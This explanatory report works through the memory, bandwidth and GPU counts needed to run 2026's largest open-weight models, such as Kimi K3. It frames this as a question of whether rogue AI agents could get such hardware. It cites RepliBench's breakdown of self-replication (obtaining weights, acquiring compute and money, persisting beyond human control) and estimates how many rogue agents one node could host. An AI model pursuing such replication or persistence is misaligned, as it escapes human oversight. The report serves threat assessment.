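# The hardware needed to run the largest open-weight AI models, and whether rogue AI agents could get it

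## What decides how much hardware a language model needs?

A large language model reads and writes text using a very long list of learned numbers, called parameters or weights. Some developers keep the parameters on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish them, and a model whose parameters anyone can download and run is called open-weight, whatever its licence allows. The largest open-weight models of 2026 have between one and three trillion parameters, and running one takes hundreds of gigabytes to more than a terabyte of fast memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can carry out long tasks. A rogue agent is one that runs and acquires resources without any person or organisation controlling it. Such an agent could benefit from a newer open-weight model only if it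 could get machines able to run that model.

*RepliBench*, a set of 20 evaluations from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, a government body that tests advanced models), separates four abilities that an agent would need to spread copies of itself across the internet. The agent would have to obtain a model's weights, replicate onto compute (get a copy running on new machines), obtain the money or computing power that further copies need, and persist on those machines without coming back under human control. According to AISI, an agent that fails some of these tasks probably cannot replicate on its own, but passing all of them would not prove that it can. An open-weight release makes the weights freely available, but an agent would still need compute. How much of an obstacle that is depends on a few quantities that anyone can work out with a calculator.

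### What the machine does for each token

A language model processes text in tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word. To write one token, the model passes the text through a stack of layers, and in each layer a processor multiplies lists of numbers by large tables of parameters. This pass produces a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, appends it to the text, and runs another pass for the next one.

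Graphics processors (GPUs) do this work because they carry out thousands of multiplications at once. A data-centre GPU does its arithmetic on one chip and keeps the parameters in fast memory beside it, called GPU memory. The chip itself can store very little. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, assumes about 50 MB of on-chip storage in a worked example, while the GPU memory of NVIDIA's H100, for years the standard data-centre GPU, holds 80 GB. The chip therefore has to fetch the parameters from GPU memory again on every pass. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which it can fetch them. An H100 has a bandwidth of about 3.3 terabytes a second, according to Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*. AMD's newer MI355X has 8 terabytes a second and more than three times the memory.

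The biggest models do not fit on any single GPU, so operators split them across several. The usual unit is the node, a server that typically holds eight data-centre GPUs. GPUs within a node exchange data over dedicated fast links, which some makers now extend across a whole rack. Data moves between nodes over a much slower network. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, give speeds of 900 gigabytes a second for the links in NVIDIA's 72-GPU GB200 rack and 50 for a good data-centre network card.

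A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model divides most of its parameters into blocks called experts, and in each layer a small router picks a few of them for each token. The machine must store all of an MoE model's parameters, but the model uses a much smaller number, called the active parameters, for any one token. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters in total and 37 billion active. Zhao and colleagues calculate that training it took about 250 billion arithmetic operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta with fewer total parameters.

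Developers have used much of that saving to build larger models. When Z.ai, another Chinese company, moved from GLM-4.7 to GLM-5 in February 2026, total parameters rose from 355 billion to 744 billion, while active parameters rose only from 32 billion to 40 billion, according to Raschka's *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (2026).

### How much memory

The memory that a running model occupies is a sum of three terms:

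memory in bytes = (parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8) + KV cache + overhead

The term in brackets is the size of the weights. The number of bits per parameter is called the model's precision, and dividing by 8 converts bits to bytes. For a long time, published weights usually had 16-bit precision. Quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits, which shrinks the weights proportionally but introduces some rounding error.

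Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters. Its weights alone take 810 GB at 16 bits per parameter, 405 GB at 8 bits and about 203 GB at 4 bits (Collabnix). A node of eight H100s has 640 GB of GPU memory, so the 16-bit version did not fit on one node. At launch, the vLLM project, which makes a widely used open-source program for running models, recommended using 8 bits on a single node or splitting the model over several nodes (vLLM, 2024). NVIDIA could fit the 4-bit version on two GPUs.

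The KV cache is the model's working memory for the text it has already read. In most designs, each layer compares the newest token with every earlier one, and for this it needs two lists of numbers per earlier token, a key and a value. Recomputing them on every pass would be very wasteful, so the program keeps them. The online textbook chapter How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* gives the size as a product:

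KV cache = 2 × bytes per number × numbers per head × key-value heads × layers × tokens

A head is one of several comparisons that a layer makes in parallel. The developer fixes everything in the product except the token count when designing the model, so the cache grows in proportion to the length of the text. The chapter uses the example of Llama 2 13B, an older model whose weights take 26 GB at 16 bits. One conversation of 8,192 tokens needs a 6.7 GB cache, so the caches for four such conversations take more memory than the weights.

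Later designs use a smaller cache, some of them much smaller. Zhao and colleagues report 516 KB per token for Llama 3.1 405B and 70 KB for DeepSeek-V3, which compresses the keys and values into a short list before storing them. *Efficient LLM Inference* (2025) estimates that a Llama 405B user with a text of 64,000 tokens needs 15.75 GB of cache, which agrees with the 516 KB figure if the cache holds 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. Thirty-two such users need 504 GB, more than the model's 8-bit weights.

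Kimi K3 takes this furthest among the very large models. Moonshot AI, also Chinese, released its weights on 27 July 2026, and with 2.8 trillion parameters it is the largest model considered here. Of its 93 layers, 69 keep a state of fixed size that the program overwrites at every token, and only 24 keep a cache that grows. *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), from LMSYS, which develops another serving program, puts the fixed state at about 54 MB per conversation on each of eight GPUs and the growing cache at about 27 KB per token. AMD (2026) calculates that even a text of a million tokens, the longest K3 accepts, adds only about 15.5 GB per GPU. So the weights take up most of the memory K3 needs, at least while there are few users.

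Those weights take 1.56 TB. Storing all 2.8 trillion parameters at 4 bits would take 1.4 TB, but Moonshot left some at higher precision. According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*, the model's configuration file exempts the attention layers (the ones that do the comparing), the experts that every token shares, and several smaller components from 4-bit storage.

Overhead is harder to estimate because it depends on the software. AMD says its own estimate excludes workspaces for the arithmetic, buffers for communication between GPUs, memory too fragmented for the allocator to use, and the runtime itself. Splitting a model across GPUs also takes extra memory, because some tables do not divide neatly and every GPU keeps its own copy. On eight GPUs, K3's 1,561 GB of weights becomes 205 GB on each, or 1,640 GB in total.

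A mixture-of-experts design reduces computation but not the memory needed to hold the model. K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts per layer for a given token, but the next token may need a different 16, so, as AMD points out, the GPUs that share the work must keep the complete set in memory. An operator can move idle experts to slower memory, but the model then runs much more slowly.

### How fast one user can go

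While a model reads a prompt, the GPU processes many tokens in a single pass, and the limit is usually arithmetic. Writing is different. Each new token depends on the one before, so the GPU has to fetch all the weights it needs in order to produce a single token, then fetch them again. Memory bandwidth becomes the limit, and a simple division gives the ceiling:

tokens per second for one user ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

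With long texts the KV cache belongs in the divisor as well, since the GPU reads that on every pass too.

For each token, the hardware reads all of a dense model's weights, which take up 810 GB for Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits. For Kimi K3, it reads much more than 52 GB, which is the size of the 104 billion active parameters listed on Moonshot's model card (Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page) at 4 bits each. The true figure is higher because Moonshot kept the parts that the model uses for every token at 16 bits.

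AMD's inventory of the weights allows a better estimate of how much data the GPUs read on each pass. The experts the router chooses from take up 1,446 GB, and it uses 16 of 896, or about 26 GB. The rest of the model is about 114 GB, of which the GPUs read about 111 GB on every pass, leaving out the image-reading parts and a table from which the program looks up only one row per token. The total is roughly 137 GB. This is consistent with Moonshot's own number, since 26 GB at slightly over 4 bits per parameter holds 48.6 billion parameters and 111 GB at 16 bits holds 55.6 billion, which add up to 104 billion.

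Eight MI355X GPUs have a combined memory bandwidth of 64 terabytes a second. On such a node the ceilings would be as follows.

| Model | Weights in memory | Weights read per token | Ceiling for one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits | 810 GB | 810 GB | about 80 tokens/s |
| Llama 3.1 405B at 4 bits | 203 GB | 203 GB | about 315 tokens/s |
| Kimi K3 as released | 1,561 GB | about 137 GB | about 465 tokens/s |

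K3 has nearly seven times the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B, but a machine with enough memory to hold K3 should still generate text faster with it than with Llama at 4 bits.

Measured speeds are much lower. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* reports 111 tokens a second for a single user on eight of NVIDIA's GB300 GPUs, which are the same generation as AMD's chip. Some of the gap arises because the division treats eight separate memories as one perfect pool. Each GPU keeps its own copy of certain tables, so it reads about 27 GB per token instead of 17 GB, an even share of the 137 GB total. That alone lowers the ceiling to about 290 tokens a second.

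Most of the remaining time is spent waiting. After a GPU finishes its part of a layer, it has to combine results with the other seven, and no GPU can continue until that exchange is complete. Epoch AI gives a base delay of 30 microseconds for one exchange on an H100 node under a common protocol, even if the GPUs are combining a single byte. Two exchanges in each of K3's 93 layers would take 5.6 milliseconds, compared with a total of 9 milliseconds per token at 111 tokens a second. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because newer hardware and better software reduce the delay. Starting each small program on the GPU also takes time, and K3's first working version, which ran at 44 tokens a second, started hundreds of them per token. LMSYS raised the speed to about 113 tokens a second by merging the small programs and the exchanges, and merging the exchanges produced the largest share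 of the gain.

Adding GPUs does little to reduce this sort of delay. When vLLM went from eight GPUs to sixteen, the combined memory bandwidth doubled, but the speed for one user rose only from 111 to 118 tokens a second. Erdil derives that there is an optimal number of GPUs, beyond which adding more makes the model slower, because the exchanges take longer as the number of GPUs grows, while the reading time per GPU shrinks. The speed of the links also matters. For DeepSeek-V3, Zhao and colleagues calculate that traffic between experts would cap speed at 67 tokens a second over network cards running at 50 gigabytes a second, and at about 1,200 over the links of a GB200 rack, though nobody had tested the higher figure.

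Speculative decoding can exceed the ceiling as written. A small draft model predicts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them all in one pass and keeps the ones it accepts, so one read of the weights can produce several tokens. The division therefore limits passes per second, and limits tokens per second only when each pass yields one token. With speculative decoding, vLLM got 331 tokens a second from K3 on eight GPUs, and LMSYS reports 423. The gain is larger when the text is more predictable. vLLM found that K3 accepted an average of 4.7 tokens per pass on code and similar tasks and 2.6 on creative writing.

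### Sharing one copy among many users

Reading the weights takes as long for one user as for fifty. Serving programs therefore batch requests, running those of many users through the layers together. Each pass produces one token for every user in the batch, which spreads the time spent reading the weights across all of them.

Batching has a natural limit, and Erdil gives a formula for it in the simple case of a dense model with short texts. The best batch size is the bytes per parameter times the GPU's arithmetic speed, divided by twice its memory bandwidth. At that size, arithmetic takes as long as reading from memory. Below it, halving the number of users doubles the cost of each token without giving anyone a faster answer. How To Scale Your Model calculates a best batch size of 240 simultaneous users for one of Google's AI chips at 16 bits.

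Few operators get near that, because the GPU has to store and read a KV cache for each user. The textbook has a calculation for a 13-billion-parameter model with a modest cache, running on eight of the Google chips. One user could get at most 240 tokens a second. With 64 users, the total rises to about 3,750 tokens a second, but each user's speed falls to 59.

The trade-off is steeper for mixture-of-experts models. A single token needs only a few experts, but a large batch needs nearly all of them, since different users' tokens go to different experts. If K3's router chose at random, a batch of 50 tokens would use about 59 per cent of the experts in each layer, and a batch of 200 about 97 per cent. *Entries for July 14, 2026* (2026), a personal blog page, therefore assumes that under load the memory must deliver all the parameters at each step, not just the active ones. K3 is quick for one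 person because each token requires little data to be read from memory, but this advantage disappears as the machine serves more users, though total output keeps rising.

Each GPU produces far more tokens when many users share the hardware. At 111 tokens a second on eight GPUs, a lone user gets about 14 tokens a second from each GPU. vLLM reports more than 2,000 per GPU on the same hardware in its high-throughput configurations, and LMSYS reports 2,633 in a setup that uses separate groups of GPUs for reading and writing. The workloads differ, so the ratio of 150 or more is rough. Rental firms charge the same for an idle GPU as for a busy one, so the cost per token falls by roughly that factor. This is presumably why Moonshot, as SemiAnalysis notes, recommends 64 or more accelerators for K3, even though eight of the largest can hold it.

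Many rogue agents could therefore share the hardware that runs one copy of the model. On AMD's node of eight MI355X GPUs, for example, K3's weights leave about 104 GB free on each GPU. If overhead takes a quarter of that, the rest can hold the working memory of roughly 50 agents, each with a history of 100,000 tokens. At that load, the node could generate at most about 40 tokens a second per agent, or 2,000 in total, and real software would deliver less. A single agent would need nearly the same machine and leave most of it idle.

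## How large are the biggest open-weight releases, and what do they need to run?

Kimi K3 is an extreme case. Most of the large open-weight models released since 2024 have 1.1 trillion parameters or fewer, and several of those would fit on a node with half the memory K3 needs. The table below lists the main releases in order. Most parameter counts for 2026 models come from two catalogues, SemiAnalysis' *Model Architectures* and Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*.

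The GPUs in the table are NVIDIA's, except for AMD's MI355X. The H100 has 80 GB of memory, the H200 141 GB, the B200 192 GB and the B300 288 GB. A tilde marks a calculated figure. Calculated download sizes assume 8 bits per parameter unless the table gives another precision, so the true download is half as large if the maker published 4-bit weights and twice as large if it published 16-bit weights. Calculated machine counts are the smallest number of eight-GPU nodes that could hold the download with a fifth of their memory left free for the KV cache and overhead.

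| Model | Weights released | Total / active parameters | Download size | Smallest machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 405B / 405B | 810 GB | 8 H100 at 8 bits, 2 GPUs at 4 bits |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671B / 37B | ~671 GB | ~8 H200 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 671B / 37B | ~671 GB | ~8 H200 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1T / 32B | ~1,000 GB | ~8 B200 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 1T / 32B | ~500 GB at 4 bits | 4 B300 or 8 H200 |
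| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1.6T / 49B | ~800 GB or more, mostly 4 bits | ~8 H200 |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | 2.8T / 104B | 1,561 GB | 8 B300 or 8 MI355X |
| Qwen3.8 (Alibaba) | after a July 2026 preview | 2.4T / 95B | ~2,400 GB | ~16 B200 |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | August 2026 | 744B / 40B | ~744 GB | ~8 H200 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | September 2026 | 552B + 196B memory module / 16B | ~748 GB | ~8 H200 |
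| Muse Spark 1.3 Open (Meta) | 15 October 2026 | 816B / 42B | ~816 GB | ~8 H200 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 29 October 2026 | 1T / 52B | ~1,000 GB | 4 B200, quantized version |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | 2.8T / 104B | ~1,561 GB, if stored like K3 | ~8 B300 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 1 December 2026 | 1.1T / 55B | ~1,100 GB | ~8 B200 |
| Hy4 (Tencent) | 2026, month uncertain | 774B / 50B | ~774 GB | ~8 H200 |

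Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed the next day that they were on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Reports from October describe the weights as still to come because Moonshot first sold access through its own service and promised the weights by 4 November, as The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro* reported. The model has about 2.8 trillion parameters, the same as K3, though some reports round this to 3 trillion. Moonshot improved on K3 by spending more computing power on the later stages of training, so anyone who had the hardware for K3 in July could probably run a better model in November on the same machine.

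DeepSeek V4.1 Pro had probably not shipped by early November. DeepSeek (2026) announced on 10 September that it would send V4 Pro requests to the smaller V4.1 Flash until V4.1 Pro launched. DeepSeek's next release, on 17 October, only updated Flash, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model*. V4.1 Pro is also missing from Artificial Analysis' list, which must date from after 4 November because it shows companies other than Moonshot already hosting K3.1 Pro.

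V4.1 Flash is also hard to measure. It uses 8 billion active parameters when processing input and 16 billion when generating output. Artificial Analysis counts 552 billion parameters in total, but SemiAnalysis lists a separate 196-billion-parameter memory module called Engram, which brings the total to 748 billion. Alibaba's smaller Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has a similar 51-billion-parameter table, indexed by short runs of tokens. A model looks up only a few rows of such a table for each token, so an operator may be able to keep the table in ordinary system memory, which is cheaper than GPU memory. If that works for Engram, V4.1 Flash needs GPU memory for only 552 billion parameters.

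For some of the other models, the download size is less certain than the parameter count. According to NVIDIA (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro stores its experts at 4 bits and everything else at 8, so its 1.6 trillion parameters take at least 800 GB. Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8 three days after K3's launch and promised to publish the weights, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Several independent hosting companies now run the model, so Alibaba evidently kept the promise. Qwen3.8's weights would take 2,400 GB at 8 bits, slightly more than a node of eight B300s holds, and 1,200 GB at 4 bits, which would fit on eight B200s.

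Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion total parameters and 55 billion active ones, according to ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model*, which relays TechCrunch. Amazon reportedly gets about 2,200 tokens a second from Ergo on its new Trainium3SR chip. The downloaded weights are unlikely to run that fast on ordinary GPUs with vLLM or SGLang.

Two models with a trillion parameters each run on four GPUs, or half a node. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that Mistral's own quantized version of Large 4 runs on four B200s, with 768 GB of memory in total. vLLM's *Kimi K2.6* recipe gives K2.6's memory requirement as about 640 GB and lists four B300s as a tested set-up. Most of the top open-weight models of late 2026 are also trillion-parameter models, but K3 needs at least twice as many GPUs of the same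 type.

### Why Kimi K3 needs eight B300s or sixteen B200s

The vLLM project says that K3 "can barely fit" on one node of eight B300s and needs at least sixteen B200s. The B200 and B300 belong to the same generation of chips, and the main difference that matters here is memory:

8 × 288 GB = 2,304 GB for a node of B300s

8 × 192 GB = 1,536 GB for a node of B200s

Hyperstack, a company that rents out GPUs, downloaded K3's 96 weight files and measured 1,560.94 GB, which is 25 GB more than the combined memory of the eight GPUs in a B200 node. The shortfall is larger in practice, because the weights take 205 GB per GPU when split across eight GPUs, and each B200 has 192 GB. A Hugging Face user recommended a server with eight GPUs of this class but assumed a 1.3 TB file, which would have fit.

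On a B300, 83 GB per GPU remain after the weights. vLLM's settings let it use 95 per cent of each GPU's memory, which leaves about 69 GB for the KV cache and everything else. AMD estimated that a million-token text takes 15.5 GB on each GPU, so four texts of that length would nearly fill the node. "Barely" is therefore a fair description for a company with thousands of customers, but a few dozen agents with shorter histories would have plenty of room. An AMD node has a little more space, because AMD lists the MI355X's memory as 288 GiB, which is about 309 GB.

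Ten B200s would have enough memory in principle, but servers usually come with eight GPUs, and the software normally cuts each table into equal slices, one per GPU. K3 represents a token as a list of 7,168 numbers, and 7,168 divides evenly by 8 and 16 but not by 10 or 12. Since eight GPUs are too few, the minimum is therefore sixteen, and two B200 nodes have nearly twice the memory that the weights need.

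Older GPUs can also run K3. vLLM's deployment recipe marks two H200 nodes as tested. Hyperstack used H100s, which are not on vLLM's list, and needed 32 of them in four nodes. The company has an interest in showing that its older GPUs are still useful, but it published the logs of the run. The model was answering requests eleven minutes after the software started, and it could call tools, read an image and accept up to a million tokens of text.

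| GPU | Memory of one eight-GPU node | GPUs for Kimi K3 | Their total memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 640 GB | 32 | 2,560 GB |
| H200 | 1,128 GB | 16 | 2,256 GB |
| B200 | 1,536 GB | 16 | 3,072 GB |
| B300 | 2,304 GB | 8 | 2,304 GB |

In every row except the last, the GPUs are in more than one server and have to exchange data many times for each token. vLLM's recipe for splitting the model over several nodes calls for InfiniBand, a fast data-centre network. Two H200 nodes in different buildings would have enough memory, but the connection between them would not be fast enough for practical use.

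NVIDIA's deployment guide says downloading the model can take several hours and starting it for the first time can take tens of minutes. At one gigabit a second, downloading 1,561 GB takes about three and a half hours.

The software to run K3 was ready when the weights came out. Moonshot announced the model on 16 July and published the weights eleven days later. vLLM's developers had suggested the gap so that they could finish and test their program on a final version of the model. Hyperstack's run was on 28 July, one day after the release. An operator with enough GPUs therefore only had to wait for K3 to download.

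### How fast K3 writes, and how a small model speeds it up

In vLLM's test on sixteen GB300 GPUs, which are B300s paired with NVIDIA's own CPUs, K3 generated 118 tokens a second for a single user. Speculative decoding, in which K3 checks tokens proposed by a small draft model, raised the speed to 370 tokens a second.

The checking pass gives the large model's probability for every token at each position. The program goes through the guesses from left to right and keeps them until it rejects one. It then replaces the rejected guess, discards everything after it, and starts another round.

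The rule for rejecting a guess keeps the quality of the text unchanged. Suppose the draft model gives a token probability q and the large model gives it probability p. In the standard method, the program accepts the token with probability

min(1, p ÷ q)

and, after a rejection, picks a replacement only from the tokens that the large model rates as more likely than the draft model does, in proportion to the difference. For example, suppose the draft model gives "Paris" 80 per cent and "Lyon" 20 per cent, while the large model gives them 60 and 40. The draft proposes "Paris" 80 per cent of the time, and the program accepts it three times out of four, which makes 60 per cent. The draft proposes "Lyon" 20 per cent of the time, and the program always accepts it. In the remaining 20 per cent of cases, the program has rejected "Paris" and substitutes "Lyon". The final text has "Paris" 60 per cent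 of the time and "Lyon" 40 per cent, exactly as if the large model had written it alone.

Inferact, a company that works on vLLM, trained K3's draft model, DSpark, and published its weights. DSpark proposes seven tokens in a single pass, using some of K3's intermediate results as input. On predictable text, K3 accepts about 4.7 tokens per round but runs only 3.1 times as fast as it does without DSpark, so each round must take about one and a half times as long as an ordinary pass.

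Part of the extra time comes from the mixture-of-experts design, because K3 needs the experts for all eight tokens to check them together. If the router chose at random, eight tokens would use about 13 per cent of the experts in each layer, compared with 2 per cent for one token, and the GPUs would read about 305 GB per pass instead of 137 GB. The measured time rises by less than that, probably because much of each pass is spent on delays between GPUs, which are about the same for eight tokens as for one.

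The speed of 370 tokens a second is close to a best case, because vLLM measured it on the predictable portion of a test set called SPEED Bench. The type of text greatly affects how often K3 accepts a guess. It has little effect on plain decoding, which vLLM measured at 118 tokens a second on random text. On creative writing, K3 accepts 2.6 tokens per round, so the gain would fall to about 1.7 times, or roughly 200 tokens a second, if a round takes the same time. An AI agent mostly writes code, commands and structured requests to tools, so its speed would probably be closer to 370 than to 200.

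The gain also shrinks on a busy machine. The GPUs process every guess, including the ones K3 rejects, and with many users they have little spare computing capacity. vLLM's recipe limits a machine with NVIDIA GPUs to 32 simultaneous requests when it uses DSpark. The draft model can estimate how likely K3 is to accept each guess, which would let vLLM skip the weak ones, but vLLM had not enabled this at launch.

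### What sixty-four GPUs buy

Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators for K3 to lower the cost per token, but the model can run on fewer. According to Hyperstack, which relays the advice, Moonshot's reason is that the model runs more efficiently when more GPUs share fast links. A single user would gain little speed from 64 GPUs, since going from eight to sixteen raised it by only 6 per cent.

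The benefit comes from dividing the work differently. On eight GPUs, operators use tensor parallelism, in which each GPU holds a slice of every table and all eight work on every token. According to vLLM, this is good for speed but leaves little effective room for the KV cache, which limits the number of users. In expert parallelism, each GPU holds several whole experts and serves its own group of users. When a token needs an expert on another GPU, the program sends the token there and gets the result back. Each user's cache then needs to be on only one GPU.

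Expert parallelism needs more GPUs because each one keeps a full copy of everything except the experts. For K3 that is about 114 GB, and the experts add 1,446 GB divided by the number of GPUs:

| GPUs | Weights on each GPU | Left over on a 288 GB GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 295 GB | none |
| 16 | 204 GB | 84 GB |
| 64 | 137 GB | 151 GB |

This agrees with vLLM's recipe, which sets a minimum of sixteen GPUs for that arrangement. With 64 GPUs, more than half of each GPU's memory is free to hold users' caches. The batches are also larger, so each expert handles many tokens every time a GPU reads it from memory. However, most tokens need experts on other GPUs, so the GPUs must exchange a great deal of data. Moonshot therefore asks for a large group of GPUs on fast links, such as NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks, rather than just any 64 GPUs in one building.

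NVIDIA's measurements suggest how much the GPU generation matters too. Its test imitates an agent workload, with a typical input of 64,000 tokens, 90 per cent of them already cached, and a typical answer of 400 tokens. NVIDIA aimed for about 50 tokens a second per user.

| Set-up | Users at once | Tokens per second per user | Tokens per second per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 H200 | 4 | 40 | 3.5 |
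| 16 GB200 | 7 | 56 | 20 |
| 16 GB300 | 24 | 58 | 62 |
| 16 GB300, two separate copies of K3 | 36 | 56 | 91 |

The comparison is uneven because only the GB300 set-ups used speculative decoding, NVIDIA simulated how many guesses K3 would accept instead of measuring it, and the last row used SGLang instead of vLLM. The H200 also has no hardware for 4-bit arithmetic, so it benefits less from K3's format. Even so, the 18-fold difference between the first and third rows is too large to come from speculative decoding alone. Old GPUs can run K3, but 32 of them serve only four agents.

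In the last row, two copies of K3, each on its own eight-GPU node, served 36 agents in total, or 18 per node. That is well below the roughly 50 that memory alone would allow, although NVIDIA kept the speed per user higher.

Companies that sell access to these models work at a much larger scale. In the Chinese version of its V4.1 Flash announcement, DeepSeek invites anyone planning a large deployment, with about 2,000 GPUs and a storage cluster, to get in touch, though the model would fit on a single node. Rogue agents could run the model at a smaller scale, but they would pay far more per token than DeepSeek does.

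### What became of large dense models

Llama 3.1 405B still appears to be the largest dense open-weight model, more than two years after Meta released it. All eleven models in Artificial Analysis' list of open models above 150 billion parameters are mixture-of-experts models. SemiAnalysis' catalogue has only two dense models, Llama 3.3 70B from December 2024 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B from August 2026. Some other dense models released since Llama 3.1 405B are larger than those two, such as Mistral's 123-billion-parameter Devstral 2 from December 2025, but none comes close to 405 billion. Meta has also switched to mixture-of-experts models, and its Muse Spark Open uses only about 5 per cent of its parameters for each token.

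If K3 were a dense model, its GPUs would have to read 1.4 TB for every token at 4 bits. Eight MI355Xs could then generate at most 46 tokens a second for one user, compared with at most about 465 for the real K3. Serving many users at once would help with the reading, since one read serves them all, but it wouldn't reduce the arithmetic for each token. A dense model multiplies each token by all 2.8 trillion parameters, 27 times the 104 billion that K3 uses. Training would also cost about 27 times as much.

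Llama 3.1 405B does about four times as much arithmetic per token as K3 because all its parameters are active. Dense models like Llama and mixture-of-experts models like K3 run on the same machines. Georgiou (2026) tested both kinds, with up to a trillion parameters, on a single node of eight AMD MI325Xs with 2 TB of memory in *Architecture-Aware LLM Inference Optimization on AMD Instinct GPUs*.

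The mixture-of-experts models of 2026 use between 3 and 7 per cent of their parameters for each token they generate. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash uses only about 1.4 per cent for each token it reads. This has shifted the main hardware problem from speed to memory. In 2024, few machines could run a 405-billion-parameter dense model quickly. Today, any machine with enough fast memory to hold a trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model can also run it at a usable speed, at least for a few users.

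### Model size against node memory

Between July 2024 and July 2026, the largest open-weight model grew by a factor of 6.9, from Llama's 405 billion parameters to K3's 2.8 trillion. The download grew by a factor of only 1.9, from 810 GB to 1,561 GB, because Llama's published weights had 16 bits per parameter and K3's average about 4.5.

Node memory also grew over the same period. The table compares the largest release of each summer with the largest NVIDIA node that companies were then selling in quantity.

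| Summer | Largest release | Bits per parameter | Download | Node of eight GPUs | Share of the node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 16 | 810 GB | H200, 1,128 GB | 72% |
| 2025 | Kimi K2 | 8 | ~1,000 GB | B200, 1,536 GB | 65% |
| 2026 | Kimi K3 | 4.5 | 1,561 GB | B300, 2,304 GB | 68% |

The share has hardly changed, though three data points are weak evidence of a trend. The first also depends on counting the H200, which was new in the summer of 2024, when most operators had H100 nodes that could not hold Llama at 16 bits. But it would make sense for developers to aim at this size. A model that takes two thirds of the best available node leaves room for the cache, and one that does not fit loses many potential users. Dell's catalogue on Hugging Face lists only one Dell server, a B300 machine, as compatible with K3.

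If developers size their largest models this way, each new model will need the newest generation of hardware to run on a single node when it is released. Older nodes will still work, but only in groups. K3, for example, needs one node of B300s, two of H200s or four of H100s. The number of older nodes needed grows with each generation, and they must share a fast network.

Not every developer is moving to larger models. Except for K3.1 Pro, every model in the first table released after K3 and Qwen3.8 has 1.1 trillion parameters or fewer. M3.1 Flash, which the Chinese company MiniMax released in October 2026, has only 428 billion, according to SemiAnalysis. DeepSeek says V4.1 Flash does better than the 1.6-trillion-parameter V4 Pro with less than half the parameters, so it is phasing out V4 Pro. DeepSeek's models may grow again, since it describes V4.1 Flash as the smallest member of a new family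 with a design meant to scale to larger models, and V4.1 Pro is still to come.

It will be hard to save as much memory again by lowering precision. Storing each parameter in about 4.5 bits instead of 16 cut its size by a factor of 3.6, and another cut that large would leave little more than one bit. If the next very large model has twice K3's parameters at the same precision, its weights will take about 3.1 TB, more than any node in these tables can hold.

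## How far can quantization shrink the newest models?

Quantization works on a model's parameters in small blocks. For each block, a program chooses a scale, divides every number by it, rounds the results to a short list of allowed values, and stores the rounded values along with the scale. When the model runs, the software multiplies by the scale again and gets numbers close to the originals. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (2026) gives the arithmetic for a common 4-bit version:

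scale = largest number in the block (ignoring its sign) ÷ 6

stored value = number ÷ scale, rounded to the nearest allowed value

reconstructed number = stored value × scale

The allowed values are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. That makes sixteen codes, the most that four bits can represent. If a block holds eight parameters and the largest is 0.30, the scale is 0.30 ÷ 6 = 0.05.

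| Original | Divided by 0.05 | Stored value | Reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 6.0 | 6 | 0.30 |
| −0.12 | −2.4 | −2 | −0.10 |
| 0.07 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.075 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.21 | −4.2 | −4 | −0.20 |
| 0.16 | 3.2 | 3 | 0.15 |
| −0.04 | −0.8 | −1 | −0.05 |
| 0.09 | 1.8 | 2 | 0.10 |

The eight original parameters take up 128 bits at 16 bits each. After quantization, the stored values take 32 bits and the scale takes 8, so the block needs 40 bits, or 5 per parameter. Real formats use blocks of 16 or 32 parameters, so the scale adds fewer bits per parameter.

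One unusually large number makes the rest of its block less accurate. If the first parameter were 1.20 instead of 0.30, the scale would be 0.20, and the other seven numbers would all round to 0, ±0.10 or ±0.20. Smaller blocks limit this loss of accuracy but need more scales.

### The formats on a model's download page

Developers name their formats after the kind of number they store. FP8 stores each parameter as an 8-bit floating-point number, a binary version of scientific notation with three bits for the digits and four for the exponent. INT4 stores each parameter as one of sixteen evenly spaced whole numbers. MXFP4 and NVFP4 both use the uneven list from the example, which has more values near zero, where most parameters lie. They differ in how they store the scale.

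| Format | Parameters per scale | Kind of scale | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 | varies | varies | about 8 |
| MXFP8 | 32 | power of two | 8.25 |
| INT4 | varies | varies | a little over 4 |
| MXFP4 | 32 | power of two | 4.25 |
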